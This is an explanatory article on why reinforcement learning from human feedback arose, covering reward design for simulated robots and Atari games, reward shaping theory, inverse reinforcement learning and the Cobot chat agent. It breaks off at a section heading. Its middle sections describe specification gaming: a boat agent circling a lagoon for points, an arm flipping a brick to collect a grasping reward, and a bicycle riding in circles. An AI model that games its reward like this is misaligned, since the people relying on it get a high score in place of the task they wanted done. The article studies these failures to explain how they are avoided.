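# Why reinforcement learning from human feedback was developed: objectives that are hard to write down, and the early control problems

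## What a reward function is, and why some goals resist being written as one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards goals defined by people's judgements of its behaviour. It became famous through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in 2022, but the method is older and did not begin with language. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces it to "hard-to-specify problems" and places many of its early uses in control, which means steering a physical or simulated system such as a walking robot.

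### The loop, the policy and the return

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced a widely used research toolkit, describes the standard setup. The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The observation is what the agent senses, such as the angles of a robot's joints or the pixels on a screen. The reward is a single number. This repeats until the run ends, for instance when the robot falls over or the player runs out of lives, and then a new run starts.

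The reward function is the rule that assigns a numerical reward to each situation and action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person has to write it. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. In recent work the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting that network to increase the total reward.

One could simply sum the rewards over a run. More often researchers count later rewards for a little less, which gives the discounted return:

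return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r_T is the reward at the last, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, or exactly 1 if there is no discounting. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, set γ to 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. Starting positions are random, and often actions are too, so the learner tries to maximise the expected return, which is the average of this sum over many runs.

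Designers convey their purpose to the agent almost entirely through the reward. Training treats two policies that earn the same return as equally good, however different they look to someone watching. A rule that ends the run when a robot falls over also carries information about the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had to remove such rules when they tried to train agents without any written reward.

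### Simulated robots and Atari games

Most of the experiments in this history took place in one of two test beds. The first is a set of simulated robots in MuJoCo, a program that computes how jointed bodies move and collide. The robots include a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. There are eleven such tasks, according to *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes the successor to the Gym toolkit. The robot models date from around 2012 and are not realistic, according to *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, an announcement from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the toolkit. Hundreds of papers, perhaps thousands, have still used them, and current algorithms solve even the hardest tasks.

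The second test bed is a library of video games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues built the interface that lets a program play them, described in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). The games appealed to researchers partly because they were designed to challenge people, so a program that played many of them well would have shown some general ability. Most of the games also display a score, and *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) held that a researcher can treat it as the reward "without issue". Researchers have to write code for each game that reads the score from the console's memory, but they don't have to decide what counts as playing well.

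Even a ready-made score, such as a video game's, is a stand-in for another goal. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) reports that in some games an agent can maximise its score by collecting small rewards in a repeating loop while ignoring what a human player would call the point of the game.

### What the Hopper robot earns

The one-legged Hopper shows what writing a reward involves when no score exists. It is a flat figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, and three hinges connect them. At each step the agent receives eleven numbers (the torso's height and tilt, three joint angles and six velocities) and puts out three, the torques on the hinges. The task is to hop forward. The documentation page for the robot, the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, gives the standard reward for each step:

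reward = 1 (while the robot is "healthy") + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques)

"Healthy" mainly means that the torso is more than 0.7 metres off the ground and tilts by less than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. The run ends if the robot leaves those limits. Otherwise it lasts 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of simulated time.

A robot that stands still for the whole run, using hardly any torque, earns about 1,000 points. The documentation lists 3,800 as the threshold score, so a robot that stays up throughout has to average about 2.8 metres per second to reach it. The effort penalty is tiny. Each torque setting ranges from −1 to 1, so running all three hinges at full torque subtracts 0.003 points per step, or three points in a run.

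None of these terms measures hopping itself. Each is somebody's guess at a measurable quantity that goes along with hopping well. Speed is a reasonable guess, but a robot that scuttled awkwardly at 2.8 metres per second would earn as much reward as one that hopped cleanly at the same speed. The limit on tilt is a guess about what falling looks like, and a human sprinter leaving the blocks would exceed it. The bonus for staying up is meant to help the learner early in training. Duan and colleagues, who used a similar bonus, explain that a hopper may otherwise get stuck diving forward, since a dive produces some speed. But a robot can also collect the bonus by standing still. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which used an earlier version of the Hopper, marks the score at which a policy has learned only to balance.

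Other researchers, writing a reward for what is nominally the same task, guessed differently:

- *Trust Region Policy Optimization* used the same three terms with an effort weight of 0.00001.
- Duan and colleagues also kept the three terms, and set the effort weight to 0.005.
- *dm_control* (2020), DeepMind's collection of control tasks, has a Hopper that earns between 0 and 1 per step for torso height and forward speed together. Its runs do not end when it falls.
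- *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) added separate terms for height and for keeping the torso upright, with a steep penalty for sinking too low, and gave effort a weight of 0.1.

The effort weights span four orders of magnitude. They are not strictly comparable, since the papers may measure effort in different units, but it is hard to believe that anyone derived them from a definition of hopping. Reward functions also reflect their designers' tastes. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) penalised hard impacts in its locomotion tasks to encourage smooth gaits rather than hopping ones. Reward functions can also contain mistakes. Until the latest version of the standard Hopper, the code gave the "healthy" bonus on every step, whether or not the robot was healthy.

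The teams behind the Gym and DeepMind Hoppers both set out to describe a robot hopping forward, but they wrote down rather different problems. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) ran the same learning algorithms on both. Two algorithms that matched or beat a popular rival on the Gym version earned no reward on DeepMind's, where the rival made at least some progress. The difference cannot be attributed to the reward function alone, because DeepMind's robot also has an extra joint. Removing the rule that ends a run after a fall also left most of the gap unexplained.

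When Christiano and colleagues borrowed the Gym robots, they removed the penalty on torque. Their human judges watched video clips, which do not show torque, so the penalty was no guide to which behaviour people would prefer.

### Tables and eggs

Hopping is still an easy case, because a simulator computes the torso's height and speed exactly and the designer only has to choose which quantities to reward. Atari games are also easy because they keep score. Outside a simulator, the designer has no such set of exact quantities to choose from. Christiano and colleagues give the example of using reinforcement learning to train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. They point out that the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensors. Those sensors provide pixels, joint angles and perhaps the pressure on the gripper, but none of them directly measures whether the table is clean.

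A designer who tries anyway might reward the robot for each crumb-coloured patch that disappears from the camera image of the table. The robot can earn this reward by sweeping the crumbs onto the floor, throwing a cloth over the table, or knocking the camera askew. The designer can add a penalty for crumbs on the floor, which needs a second camera, and a condition that the table stay in view. The reward still doesn't cover the half-finished cup of coffee, which a person would leave alone, or the dried ring underneath it, which a person would wipe up. Each repair adds another term, like those in the Hopper's reward, and another weight to guess. Christiano and colleagues expect that a simple reward of this kind will often produce behaviour that scores well without satisfying the designer.

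A cook stops scrambling an egg when it looks right, and people disagree about when that is. A thermometer would help a little, but even a perfect detector of finished scrambled eggs would give the learner almost no useful feedback, because a robot arm that starts by moving at random will not scramble an egg by accident. The designer would have to add rewards for intermediate steps, such as holding the whisk. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that such rewards often go to behaviour that usually accompanies success but has no value in itself.

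A hard-to-specify objective is a goal whose fulfilment people can recognise but cannot readily write as a reward function. A goal can be hard to achieve and still be easy to specify. Winning at Go is extremely hard, but its reward function is just 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Christiano and colleagues observed in 2017 that the recent successes of reinforcement learning had come in domains where the reward was well specified. The definition says "readily" because somebody with enough cameras and patience could probably write a tolerable reward for cleaning one particular table, but they would have to start again with the next table. The definition also excludes goals whose fulfilment nobody can judge by looking, since it requires that people can recognise success.

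### Writing, showing and judging

A person can convey a goal to a learning system by writing a reward function, demonstrating the desired behaviour, or judging the system's attempts.

To write a reward function, a person must turn the goal into measurable quantities, weigh them against each other, and foresee how a learner might collect the reward without doing the job. The last of these is the hardest. *dm_control* reports that it was "surprisingly easy" to write tasks that a learner could solve with unexpected strategies, which the paper calls cheats. The developers therefore ran several learning algorithms on every task, examined the resulting behaviour, and revised the task until they were satisfied. So even experts writing rewards for simulated robots relied on people to watch the behaviour and judge whether it was right, although this judgement was not a formal part of the method.

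A person can demonstrate a task instead of writing a reward function for it, but only if they can do the task with the machine's body. This is plausible for wiping a table with a human-like arm, but much less so for controlling the Hopper, whose three torques change 125 times per simulated second. *dm_control* notes that people cannot solve many such tasks with ordinary input devices because there is too much to control at once. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about robots with many joints and a very non-human shape. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a system that learns from demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

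Judging requires the least skill from the person. The contractors who judged the Hopper for Christiano and colleagues in 2017 didn't need to know about torques or discount factors. Their instructions were to prefer the clip in which the middle of the robot moved further to the right, and if the two were roughly tied, the one in which it was higher. But judging takes time, and modern reinforcement learning systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to judge in full. The 2017 algorithm got around this by training a second network to predict the judgements and using its predictions as the reward. As the torque example showed, judges can also assess only what they can see, and no algorithm removes that limit.

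### The name

The idea of learning from judgements is much older than the name RLHF. Kaufmann and colleagues trace its modern form to two groups who independently introduced "preference-based reinforcement learning" in 2011, in which the learner receives judgements that one behaviour is better than another instead of numerical rewards. Christiano and colleagues still used the older term in 2017. Their paper contains the phrase "reinforcement learning from actual human feedback", but uses it to describe other people's experiments. The present name came into use in 2021 and 2022, through work on language models by Askell and colleagues and by Ouyang and colleagues, and at first it meant much the same thing as the old one. Usage has since changed, and Kaufmann and colleagues treat RLHF as the broader category, which includes numerical scores, corrections, advice and comments in plain language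 as well as comparisons, though they concede that not everyone distinguishes the terms this way.

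## Hand-written rewards and how they failed, 1990s to 2017

A reward given only for success is easy to write and hard to misinterpret, but it can't teach a robot that never succeeds by accident, like the egg-scrambling arm. A learner improves by comparing runs that earned more reward with runs that earned less, and every run by such a robot earns zero.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem at DeepMind, as they describe in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. Their simulated arm had six joints, plus three in its fingers, and 7.5 seconds to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. When the team rewarded only finished stacks, the arm did not learn the task. When they started each run with the brick already in the gripper, the same reward was enough, and the first successful policies appeared after about 200,000 steps. The reward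 was correct, but the learner never came across it from the ordinary starting position.

The usual remedy is reward shaping, adding intermediate rewards to guide the learner towards the final one. Popov and colleagues gave 1 point for each step on which the bricks were stacked, and added 0.25 for each step on which the arm held the first brick off the table. The arm slowly learned to grasp, but not to stack. A further 0.125 for having the fingers near the brick made it learn to grasp sooner, but it still didn't stack. It learned the whole task only when the team also added rewards that rose smoothly as the fingers approached the brick and as the brick approached its destination.

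But all of these extra rewards are for something other than a stack of bricks, so a learner can collect them without ever building one. Researchers already knew in the 1990s that this could cause serious problems.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and steer it to a goal. A rider that keeps falling over will not reach a distant goal by luck, so in their first experiments they also rewarded the program for driving towards the goal. They did not penalise it for driving away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

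The reward encouraged the bicycle to ride in circles. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets 60 metres closer to a goal outside the circle during one half of each lap, and 60 metres further away during the other half. It received a reward for moving closer but no penalty for moving away, so every lap earned about as much as the last. Circles of a certain radius are also physically very stable for a bicycle, so riding in them helped it balance.

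A roughly correct fix is to take away as much reward when the bicycle moves away from the goal as it earns for approaching. The following year, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this idea into a general theorem.

### Bonuses that cancel

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives a compact statement of their method. The designer assigns a number Φ (phi), called the potential, to every state the learner can be in. More promising states get higher numbers. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns a bonus on top of the ordinary reward:

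F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, so the bonus is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one.

In this example, a bicycle can ride a loop through four places, A, B, C and D, which are 30, 20, 10 and 20 metres from the goal. The potential is minus the distance in tens of metres, so A has −3, B −2, C −1, D −2 and the goal 0. For now, γ is 1, so there is no discounting.

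| Move | Distance to goal | Bonus for approaching only | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 30 m to 20 m | +1 | +1 |
| B to C | 20 m to 10 m | +1 | +1 |
| C to D | 10 m to 20 m | 0 | −1 |
| D to A | 20 m to 30 m | 0 | −1 |
| Whole lap | back to 30 m | +2 | 0 |

Suppose that reaching the goal earns 10 points and ends the run. A bicycle that rides from A through B and C to the goal earns 13 points, 3 of them from bonuses. Under the one-sided bonus, seven laps of the loop earn more than that, and a run of 1,000 moves allows 250 laps, worth 500 points. Under the potential-based bonus, laps earn nothing, and the bonuses can total at most 3 points, which the bicycle gets by reaching the goal.

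The γ in the formula makes the same cancellation work when the learner discounts later rewards. Over three moves, the discounted bonuses add up as follows:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The potentials of the states in between cancel out. The remaining positive term shrinks to zero if the run goes on for ever, and is zero if the run ends at a goal with potential 0. This leaves only −Φ₀, which depends on where the learner started, not on what it did. With γ at 0.99, a bicycle collects exactly 3 discounted points in bonuses whether it goes straight from A to the goal or circles for ever, so the prize makes going to the goal worth more. Under the one-sided bonus, circling for ever is worth about 50 discounted points and going straight to the goal about 13, including the prize.

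The bonus adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it cannot change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, under standard conditions, any policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal without it.

Many learning algorithms keep an estimate of how much reward will follow from each action in each state. Wiewiora proved that a learner receiving potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potentials added to its estimates. For nearly all the usual ways of choosing actions, the two also behave identically. The potential is thus a first guess about how promising each state is, which experience then corrects. But in tasks with a goal to find, a learner whose initial estimates are too low may need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions.

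### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem holds whether or not the original reward expresses the designer's goal. If a robot is rewarded when crumbs disappear from a camera image, sweeping them onto the floor is still optimal after potential-based shaping is added, and the robot may just learn to do it faster.

It also requires the designer to separate the real reward from the reward added to help the agent learn. This is easy for the bicycle, where the real reward is for arriving, and harder for the Hopper. The Hopper's bonus for staying up is clearly help, but its reward for forward speed could be either the goal or just another hint at what good hopping looks like.

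Even with a clear goal, shaping the reward for a real robot took some care. In the children's game ball-in-a-cup, the player swings a ball on a string and catches it in a cup. The obvious reward is 1 for a catch and 0 for a miss. To give credit for getting close, roboticists training a real arm first based the reward on the smallest distance between ball and cup during the attempt. The arm learned to hit the cup with the ball from below or from the side, which is easier than catching it and brings the ball very close.

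The repaired reward used the fact that a ball can only enter a cup from above. It ignored everything except the moment when the ball passed the level of the rim on its way down, and depended on the horizontal distance to the cup at that moment:

reward = exp(−100 × (horizontal distance)²)

If the distance is in metres, a ball falling through the centre of the cup earns 1, a miss by 10 centimetres earns about 0.37, and a miss by 20 centimetres earns about 0.02. This reward stopped the bumping. But an attempt in which the ball never rises above the rim now earns zero, however close it comes, so the arm might again never find a reward. The researchers got round this by first moving the arm through the motion by hand. Its copy of their movement missed the cup by several centimetres, but after about 75 rounds of learning the ball was going in regularly.

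By the early 2010s, roboticists regarded the reward function as one of the surprisingly difficult parts of robot learning, and thought it could determine whether a task was feasible at all. A robot rewarded for bouncing a ball on a racket up to a certain height may instead raise the racket with the ball resting on it. A table tennis robot may earn a high reward by hitting the ball very hard, but wear out its parts.

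### A boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of this kind, in which nobody at OpenAI had added a shaping reward. The case involves CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives players points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course.

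OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal set of racing tests. The agent it trained found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just after they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

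The problem was the points for targets. They do no harm when a player already wants to finish, because collecting targets and racing mostly go together. In the lagoon, however, the agent could collect targets without racing, and it was rewarded only for points. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat the targets as a shaping reward that is not potential-based. That description fits because the boat gains points for hitting a target and loses none when it goes back to hit it again. Making the target points cancel out would not have been enough to make the boat race, since the agent would also have needed a reward for finishing, and OpenAI mentions none in the game's score.

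The post's suggestions include learning from human demonstrations and having people evaluate the agent's runs. OpenAI speculated that a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the boat from going round in circles. It had not tested this on the game, but the idea is easy to believe because a person can tell from a few seconds of video that the boat is not racing.

### A brick upside down

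The DeepMind arm failed in a different way. It was rewarded for grasping when it lifted the first brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, which Popov and colleagues assumed was possible only if the arm was holding the brick. In one version of the reward, however, they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as the bottom face. The arm flipped the brick so that its bottom face was on top, and collected the grasping reward without picking anything up.

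The arm also failed in two other ways. In one case, it learned to reach for the brick and grasp it, but with a grip unsuitable for stacking. In the other, it kept holding the brick instead of stacking it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began.

That last failure differs from the bicycle's circles, which really were the higher-scoring option. With the weights the team finally chose, holding a brick could earn at most 0.5 points per step, or 75 over a 150-step run, while policies that reliably stacked earned more than 100. If the earlier weights were similar, stacking was the better policy, but the learner had to give up the steady reward for holding the brick to discover that, and it didn't. A reward function can therefore have the right optimum and still lead a learner into a habit that it does not get out of.

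DeepMind's team fixed its reward, and the final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions, after fewer than 10 million steps of training. The team also found a way to avoid most of the shaping. They started runs at random points along successful attempts by an already trained controller, so the learner was often close to a finished stack. The plain reward of 1 for a stack was then enough, and training took about 1 million steps. This works well if someone can supply the successful attempts, either from a controller that already works or from a person guiding the arm.

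### Reward hacking

Researchers use the terms reward hacking and specification gaming for behaviour like that of the boat and the brick-flipping arm, where the learner earns high reward in a way that defeats the purpose the reward was meant to express. OpenAI's post linked the boat race to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that lists reward hacking among its problems. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of such behaviour.

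The name is a little unfair because, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, it blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed function. Whether such behaviour is a failure also depends on the purpose of the experiment. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if researchers only want to know how well a learning algorithm can maximise a score, an agent that finds a loophole has done well. The loophole becomes a problem when someone wants the agent to do the intended task, such as stacking bricks.

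They also argue that better algorithms make the problem worse. A weak learner may never find the lagoon and may race more or less as intended, but a strong one finds it and stays there. A reward function can therefore seem fine for years and then fail when someone trains a better agent on it. Designers learn rather little about how later algorithms will behave by testing the reward with current ones.

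*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* shows mathematically that almost any imperfect reward is hackable in principle. A true reward and a stand-in for it are unhackable if raising the expected return on the stand-in can never lower the expected return on the true reward. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose their actions at random, this holds only if one of the rewards is constant, and so expresses no goal, or if both rank every policy the same way, as when the stand-in is a copy of the true reward with potential-based shaping added.

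The result covers every conceivable policy, but a real learner visits only some of them. The same paper shows that useful unhackable pairs always exist when the set of policies is finite. A stand-in may also be hackable only through behaviour that no learner will ever find, though the designer usually cannot tell in advance whether this is the case.

### Can better engineering fix it?

An engineer could fairly reply that these failures were bugs, and that they call for more care and better tools but give no reason to stop writing rewards by hand. The roboticists got the ball into the cup by changing the reward, as DeepMind did to get its arm to stack. Krakovna and colleagues themselves sketch a fuller description of a stacked brick, in which its top face must be above its bottom face and its bottom face must line up with the top of the other brick.

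The reply is convincing for tasks like stacking two bricks, where a simulator tracks the position of every object, but less so for driving, which involves progress, collisions, traffic law, comfort, fuel and the interests of people outside the car. Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including all those they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten closely, mostly by writing to the researchers.

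At least 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping to encourage cars to stay near the centre of the lane, avoid changing lanes or steer straight. These are reasonable habits, but a car should sometimes change lanes, for instance to get away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Of the 13 papers, eight were studied closely, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed any guarantee like the one Ng, Harada and Russell had proved two decades earlier.

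Knox and colleagues then compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Practically anyone would prefer the car to stay parked. The researchers could calculate the total reward for both outcomes under nine of the reward functions, and in seven of them the total was higher for the crash.

The two that passed did poorly on a harder test, which measures how high the risk of crashing must be before staying parked scores better than driving. Suppose a successful trip earns 100 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 50. Driving then has a positive expected return as long as more than one trip in three succeeds, so a car that crashes on six trips out of ten should still set off. To make staying parked the better choice at anything worse than one crash in 100,000 trips, the penalty for a crash would have to be about 10 million points. Even under the most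 cautious of the nine reward functions, driving would have scored better than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate.

These numbers come from papers about research prototypes, not cars on sale, and one paper used a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply. Knox and colleagues also computed the totals without discounting, although nearly all the papers discounted rewards during training. A low penalty can make learning easier. If the penalty for a crash is 10 million points, a learner that still drives badly will score best by not moving, and it will never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a fairly competent policy, or raising the penalty gradually as the driving improves. That seems sensible, but it means the designer has to manage a schedule of rewards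 as well as choose the final one.

Eight of the ten teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed these functions, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, looked at what it did, changed the weights or the terms, and repeated this until the agent drove acceptably. An advantage of this process is that designers can catch and remove loopholes as they work. Knox and colleagues think this may be why, in the driving papers, they found no spectacular loopholes like the boat's lagoon.

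Designing a reward by trial and error also has a drawback that is hard to see from the results. The designer tunes the reward to one learning algorithm, one length of training and one set of test roads, and it may work badly with others. Knox and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a statistical model fits its own data closely and new data poorly. They suspect that trial-and-error design is common well beyond driving, but their only evidence for that is informal conversations with other researchers. In 2021 they knew of no research on the consequences of the practice.

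Like the developers of DeepMind's control tasks, these designers relied on their own judgements of what they saw. Those judgements contained much of the information about the goal, but the agent received it only through someone's guess about which weight to change. Knox and colleagues note, in discussing their crash test, that people find it hard to score drives consistently but sometimes find it easy to say which of two is better.

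Better tools for designing and checking rewards have been slow to arrive. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, still described designing and tuning the reward as often the main challenge in developing a reinforcement learning system. For driving, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) looked for a comprehensive method of validating reward functions and found only eight manual checks proposed by Knox and colleagues. The review judged one of these, checking whether the reward encourages undesired behaviour, impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

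## Learning the goal from demonstrations and from live praise, 2000 to 2017

While engineers kept adjusting reward functions by hand, other researchers tried to learn the goal from a person without asking anyone to write it down. Some recorded a person doing the task and inferred a reward that would explain the behaviour. Others let a person watch the learner and praise or scold it as it acted.

### Working backwards from behaviour

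Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who had proved the shaping theorem with Daishi Harada in 1999, set out the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that maximises a given reward function, while the inverse problem is to find the reward function from the policy or from recordings of someone following it.

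If a program knew what a driver was trying to achieve, it could work out what to do in traffic that the driver never met. Copying the driver's recorded actions would be simpler, but Abbeel and Ng (2004) point out in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that blindly following a recorded drive would not work on a highway, because the traffic is different each time.

Many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Suppose the reward is 1 point per step, whatever happens. With a discount factor of 0.99, every policy then earns 100 discounted points in a run that never ends. A driver who rams other cars earns as much as a careful driver, so both are optimal under this reward.

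Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture on the 2000 paper, derives the general condition for rewards that depend only on the state. Let V(s) be the expected return that the demonstrated policy earns when it starts from state s. The policy is optimal exactly when, in every state:

average V of the next state after the policy's action ≥ average V of the next state after any other action

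Under the constant reward, V is 100 everywhere. The two sides are always equal, and every policy passes.

Excluding constant rewards still leaves many reward functions that explain the same optimal behaviour. Doubling a reward function leaves its optimal policies unchanged, and so does adding a potential-based bonus, by the same theorem that showed this kind of shaping to be safe. Someone inferring a reward from optimal behaviour therefore can't tell whether it includes such a bonus, however much behaviour they record.

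Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward doesn't change which behavior is best. But a driver who always keeps right may prefer the right lane or may be avoiding traffic in the other lanes. Both explanations fit the recording, and they lead to different driving on a road where the right lane is busiest.

### Matching the driver's totals

Pieter Abbeel and Ng found a way to imitate a driver without identifying the driver's true reward function. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify a reward function for driving well. It would have to weigh following distance, speed, lane changes, pedestrians and much else. They added in a footnote that the true reward is perhaps "personal happiness", which is easy to state in English but of no use to a learning algorithm.

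Their method assumes that the designer can list the features that matter, such as being in the right lane or having just hit another car, and that the driver's reward is some weighted sum of them. Nobody needs to know the weights. For any policy, one can measure how much of each feature it collects over a run, on average and with the usual discounting. The policy's expected return is then:

return = w₁ × (total of feature 1) + w₂ × (total of feature 2) + …

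If the learner's totals equal the driver's, their returns are equal whatever the weights are. Suppose both average 60 discounted steps in the right lane and no collisions. Their returns are equal if a step in the right lane adds 1 point and a collision subtracts 100, and also if the step adds 5 and the collision subtracts 2. If the totals are only close, the returns are close, provided the weights are not too large.

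The algorithm finds such a policy by repeated guessing:

1. Start with any policy and measure its totals.
2. Find the weights that put the driver ahead of every policy found so far by the widest possible margin.
3. Train a new policy to maximise the reward with those weights, and measure its totals.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no choice of weights puts the driver ahead by more than a small margin.

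Abbeel and Ng proved that this procedure always stops after a limited number of rounds. Some mixture of the policies, with one drawn at random at the start of each run, then does almost as well as the driver under the driver's unknown reward. A person can also look through the policies and pick a good one.

They tested the method on a simulated highway, where their car travelled at 56 miles an hour, faster than all the others. It could use any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nice" style, the driver put avoiding collisions first, then preferred the right lane, the middle lane, the left lane and off the road, in that order. In the "nasty" style, the driver hit as many cars as possible. For each recording, the researchers ran the algorithm for 30 rounds, then inspected the resulting policies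 and selected one.

The selected policies reproduced all five styles, as far as anyone could tell by looking. There was no score to report, since nobody had written a reward. For the nice style, the figures came out as follows:

| Feature | Driver's share of the run | Learner's share | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.077 |
| Off the road, left | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.044 |
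| Left lane | 13.3% | 9.0% | +0.008 |
| Middle lane | 20.3% | 22.9% | +0.008 |
| Right lane | 59.8% | 60.4% | +0.032 |
| Off the road, right | 6.6% | 7.6% | −0.004 |

The shares match fairly well. Abbeel and Ng say that the weights generally make intuitive sense, and they mostly do, but they differ from the preferences the driver stated. The driver preferred the middle lane to the left, yet the weights for those two lanes are nearly the same. The weights also make leaving the road on the left about twelve times as bad as leaving it on the right, a distinction the driver never mentioned. In the two recorded minutes, the driver happened to swerve only to the right.

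None of this contradicts the theory, which guarantees matching behaviour but nothing about the weights. It is a reason to be careful about using the weights on a different road.

The approach also spread to physical machines. In a lecture named after the paper *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ge lists walking on four legs among the previously unsolved control problems that apprenticeship learning made solvable.

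### Where demonstrations stop

Nobody can demonstrate a task with a body like the Hopper's, and people who can do a task still make mistakes. Abbeel and Ng assume that the driver is trying to maximise some reward, "without necessarily succeeding", and they guarantee that the learner will do about as well as the driver. If the driver wanders off the road through inattention, the learner will match that too. Nothing in the recording separates this mistake from a swerve to avoid a car, which was sometimes necessary in their simulator. If a demonstration is clumsy enough, there may be no sensible reward that would score it above the alternatives.

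Feature matching spares the designer from guessing the weights, but the designer still has to guess which features to measure. Fifteen were enough for the highway, where the simulator provided the car's lane and its distance from the next car. For the table-cleaning robot, the obvious feature is whether the table is clean, but its sensors do not measure that. Abbeel and Ng listed the automatic construction of features among the problems still to solve.

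At the end of their driving experiment, two people who could not write down a reward for good driving looked at the policies and picked the one that drove as they wanted.

### Cobot

Learning directly from such judgements began in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where users moved between rooms, talked, and typed verbs to hug or comfort one another. Cobot was a program that logged in like any other user and spent most of its time in a busy public room. At first it responded only when someone addressed it.

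*Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes what happened when the researchers let the program Cobot act on its own initiative. Every few minutes it chose one of nine options, such as suggesting a topic, introducing two users to each other, remarking on how quiet the room was, or saying nothing. The researchers could have written rules for when each action was welcome, but they expected such rules to be inaccurate and quickly outdated. So they gave users two new verbs, "reward" and "punish". The program also counted a hug as a weaker reward and a spank as a weaker punishment. Users had been hugging and spanking Cobot long before it could learn from either, according to *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000).

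Between May and October 2000 Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. Most users lost interest quickly, and 218 of the 254 gave feedback 20 times or fewer. One user, User M, gave 594 of the rewards and punishments. The researchers had expected uneven feedback, so they had the program learn each user's tastes separately so that one person could not determine its behaviour for everyone.

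User M liked "roll calls", a LambdaMOO word game in which people sign up to a statement, such as that they are tired of Monica Lewinsky. Cobot learned a policy for User M that chose roll calls 99 percent of the time. For User S, another keen trainer, its policy chose remarks about the room 38 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for a program choosing at random. For the great majority of users, Cobot learned hardly any preference.

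Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, but Isbell and colleagues give two reasons why this did not mean, as it ordinarily would, that the program was getting worse. People in LambdaMOO valued novelty, so an action that amused them in May could annoy them by October. Satisfied users also stopped bothering to reward the program. Users M and S both gave feedback less often as the experiment went on, even though Cobot had learned what they liked.

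A video game gives the same number of points for the thousandth target as for the first. Human trainers get bored and do not praise repeated successes as consistently, so an algorithm that tries to maximize praise misinterprets their feedback.

### Rewarding what comes next

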